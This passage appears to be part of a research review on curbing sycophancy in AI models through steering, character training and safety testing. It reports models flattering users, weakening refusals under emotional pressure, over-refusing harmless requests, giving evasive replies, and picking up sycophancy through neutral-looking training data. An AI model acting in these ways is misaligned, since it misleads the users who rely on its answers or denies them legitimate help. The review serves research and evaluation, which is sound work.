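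Steering offers a way to reduce sycophancy without retraining. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models towards the roles of sceptic, judge and devil's advocate, then asked them 300 philosophical questions in which the user had already given an opinion. They took the steering directions from other researchers, who had made them by comparing a model's activations when it played a role with its activations as an ordinary assistant.

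| Steering | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None: answers agreeing with the user | 59.7% | 84% |
| Towards sceptic | −9.6 points | −18.1 points |
| Towards judge | −9.3 points | −4.4 points |
| Towards devil's advocate | −8.7 points | −16.6 points |
| Away from sycophancy | −8.9 points | −20.9 points |

In Gemma, the borrowed roles worked about as well as a direction made specifically for sycophancy. When steered towards the sceptic or the judge, Qwen also gave the right answer to all 16 simple factual claims in a further test, so it wasn't just contradicting everything. But random directions also weakened Qwen's preference for agreeing, so some of the effect in Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any way. A role's name also doesn't reliably predict its effect, since steering towards a scientist or a contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, while steering away from them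 reduced it in Qwen. Kelkar and colleagues didn't measure warmth or refusal. A developer would need to check both, given that steering Claude away from love made it blunt as well as less sycophantic.

Character training aims for a deeper change. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) start with about ten first-person principles, such as a willingness to tease gently. A teacher model answers questions while following the principles, and the student model learns to prefer those answers to its own. The student then writes reflections on its character, holds conversations with itself, and trains on both.

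Of their 11 personas, the "loving" one validates feelings and offers gentle support, while the "flourishing" one tells hard truths and puts humanity's good first. When the researchers measured which traits the trained models preferred to display, the flourishing persona moved further from sycophancy than the loving one. This suggests that a developer can train a benevolent character to be candid from the start. The trained personas were also more likely than prompted ones to persist when users told the model to drop them.

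However, the main experiments don't measure compliance with harmful requests. The paper does give an example of each persona's reply to someone asking where to buy steroids, and describes all the replies as refusals. The casual persona says it isn't comfortable helping, which is a warm refusal. The poetic persona's reply is about rivers carving stone, which is closer to an evasion. Maiya and colleagues also report almost no loss of ability, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell by about seven points with both benevolent personas.

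*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a student model can also pick up sycophancy from a teacher through preference data in which every example looks neutral. Filtering out suspicious examples helped only when it removed a large part of the data. A developer therefore can't establish that a warm model is safe by inspecting its training data.

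### Less sycophancy is not the same as more refusal

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested whether reducing sycophancy also protects refusal. They trained three Qwen3.5 models on flattering replies. In some copies, they added a sycophancy direction to the activations during training and removed it afterwards. The direction supplied the flattery, so the model had less of it to learn.

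The method reduced sycophancy but hardly affected refusal of plain harmful requests. In the largest model, sycophancy was 53.5 points lower than after ordinary training on the same replies, while refusal was only 1.7 points higher. In the smallest, sycophancy was 43 points lower, but refusal was also 7.1 points lower.

The results differed when the researchers put emotional pressure on the model by adding a line to the same requests that appealed to trust, praise, dependence or disappointment. Ordinary training on flattering replies had reduced refusal of these requests by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Selected copies trained with the added direction refused 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points more often than the ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues call some of these training recipes exploratory, so the size of the recovery is uncertain. Still, testing only plain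 requests would have missed most of the benefit.

### What to measure before release

These results imply that a developer should test all four outcomes separately, and pair each test with one for the opposite failure. Without the second test, a model could pass by refusing everything or by never changing its mind.

| Outcome | What to send | Opposite failure to check |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Questions with known answers | Declining questions it could answer |
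| Sycophancy | The same questions with a false belief attached | Ignoring a user who is right |
| Harmful compliance | Plain harmful requests | Refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous |
| Jailbreak susceptibility | Disguised versions of those requests | Refusing harmless requests with similar wording |

Testing how a model responds to users who are right matters because sycophancy may be a useful ability misapplied. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models defer to users partly because they generally revise answers when given new information, so suppressing either tendency can suppress the other. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) adds that the two tendencies separate when a model has room to finish reasoning. Tests should therefore allow full replies and report how often pushback corrects a mistake as well as how often it causes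 one.

Each test should run in a neutral context and again with sad, happy and pressuring messages. Sad messages exposed factual errors in some warm models, cheerful remarks made answers less safe, and appeals to trust exposed weak refusals. *EmoRSS* (2026) finds that emotional wording can also cause the opposite failure, making models refuse harmless requests.

The tests should last several turns, with the user objecting to a refusal or correction and asking again. In the *FIGS* conversations, 94% of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited came after the first reply, compared with the 80% expected if failures were spread evenly over five replies. The scenarios are designed to build up pressure, but some real users also press harder as a conversation continues.

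The developer should compare the warm model with a matched control that differs only in tone. The developer should also compare it with the original model, because users will notice a loss of safety whatever caused it. Results from another model can't replace these comparisons. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that the same persona trait can have very different effects on different models and attacks. This is also a reason not to treat low agreeableness as a general safeguard.

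In the safety tests, the judge should sort replies into harmful help, clear refusal and evasion, and score their warmth separately. Four outcomes, four emotional contexts and two conversation lengths make 32 comparisons between the warm model and its control. Even if warmth had no effect, one or two would probably look significant at the usual 5% level. The developer should therefore decide before testing how large a loss of safety would block the release, and repeat any alarming result on new prompts.
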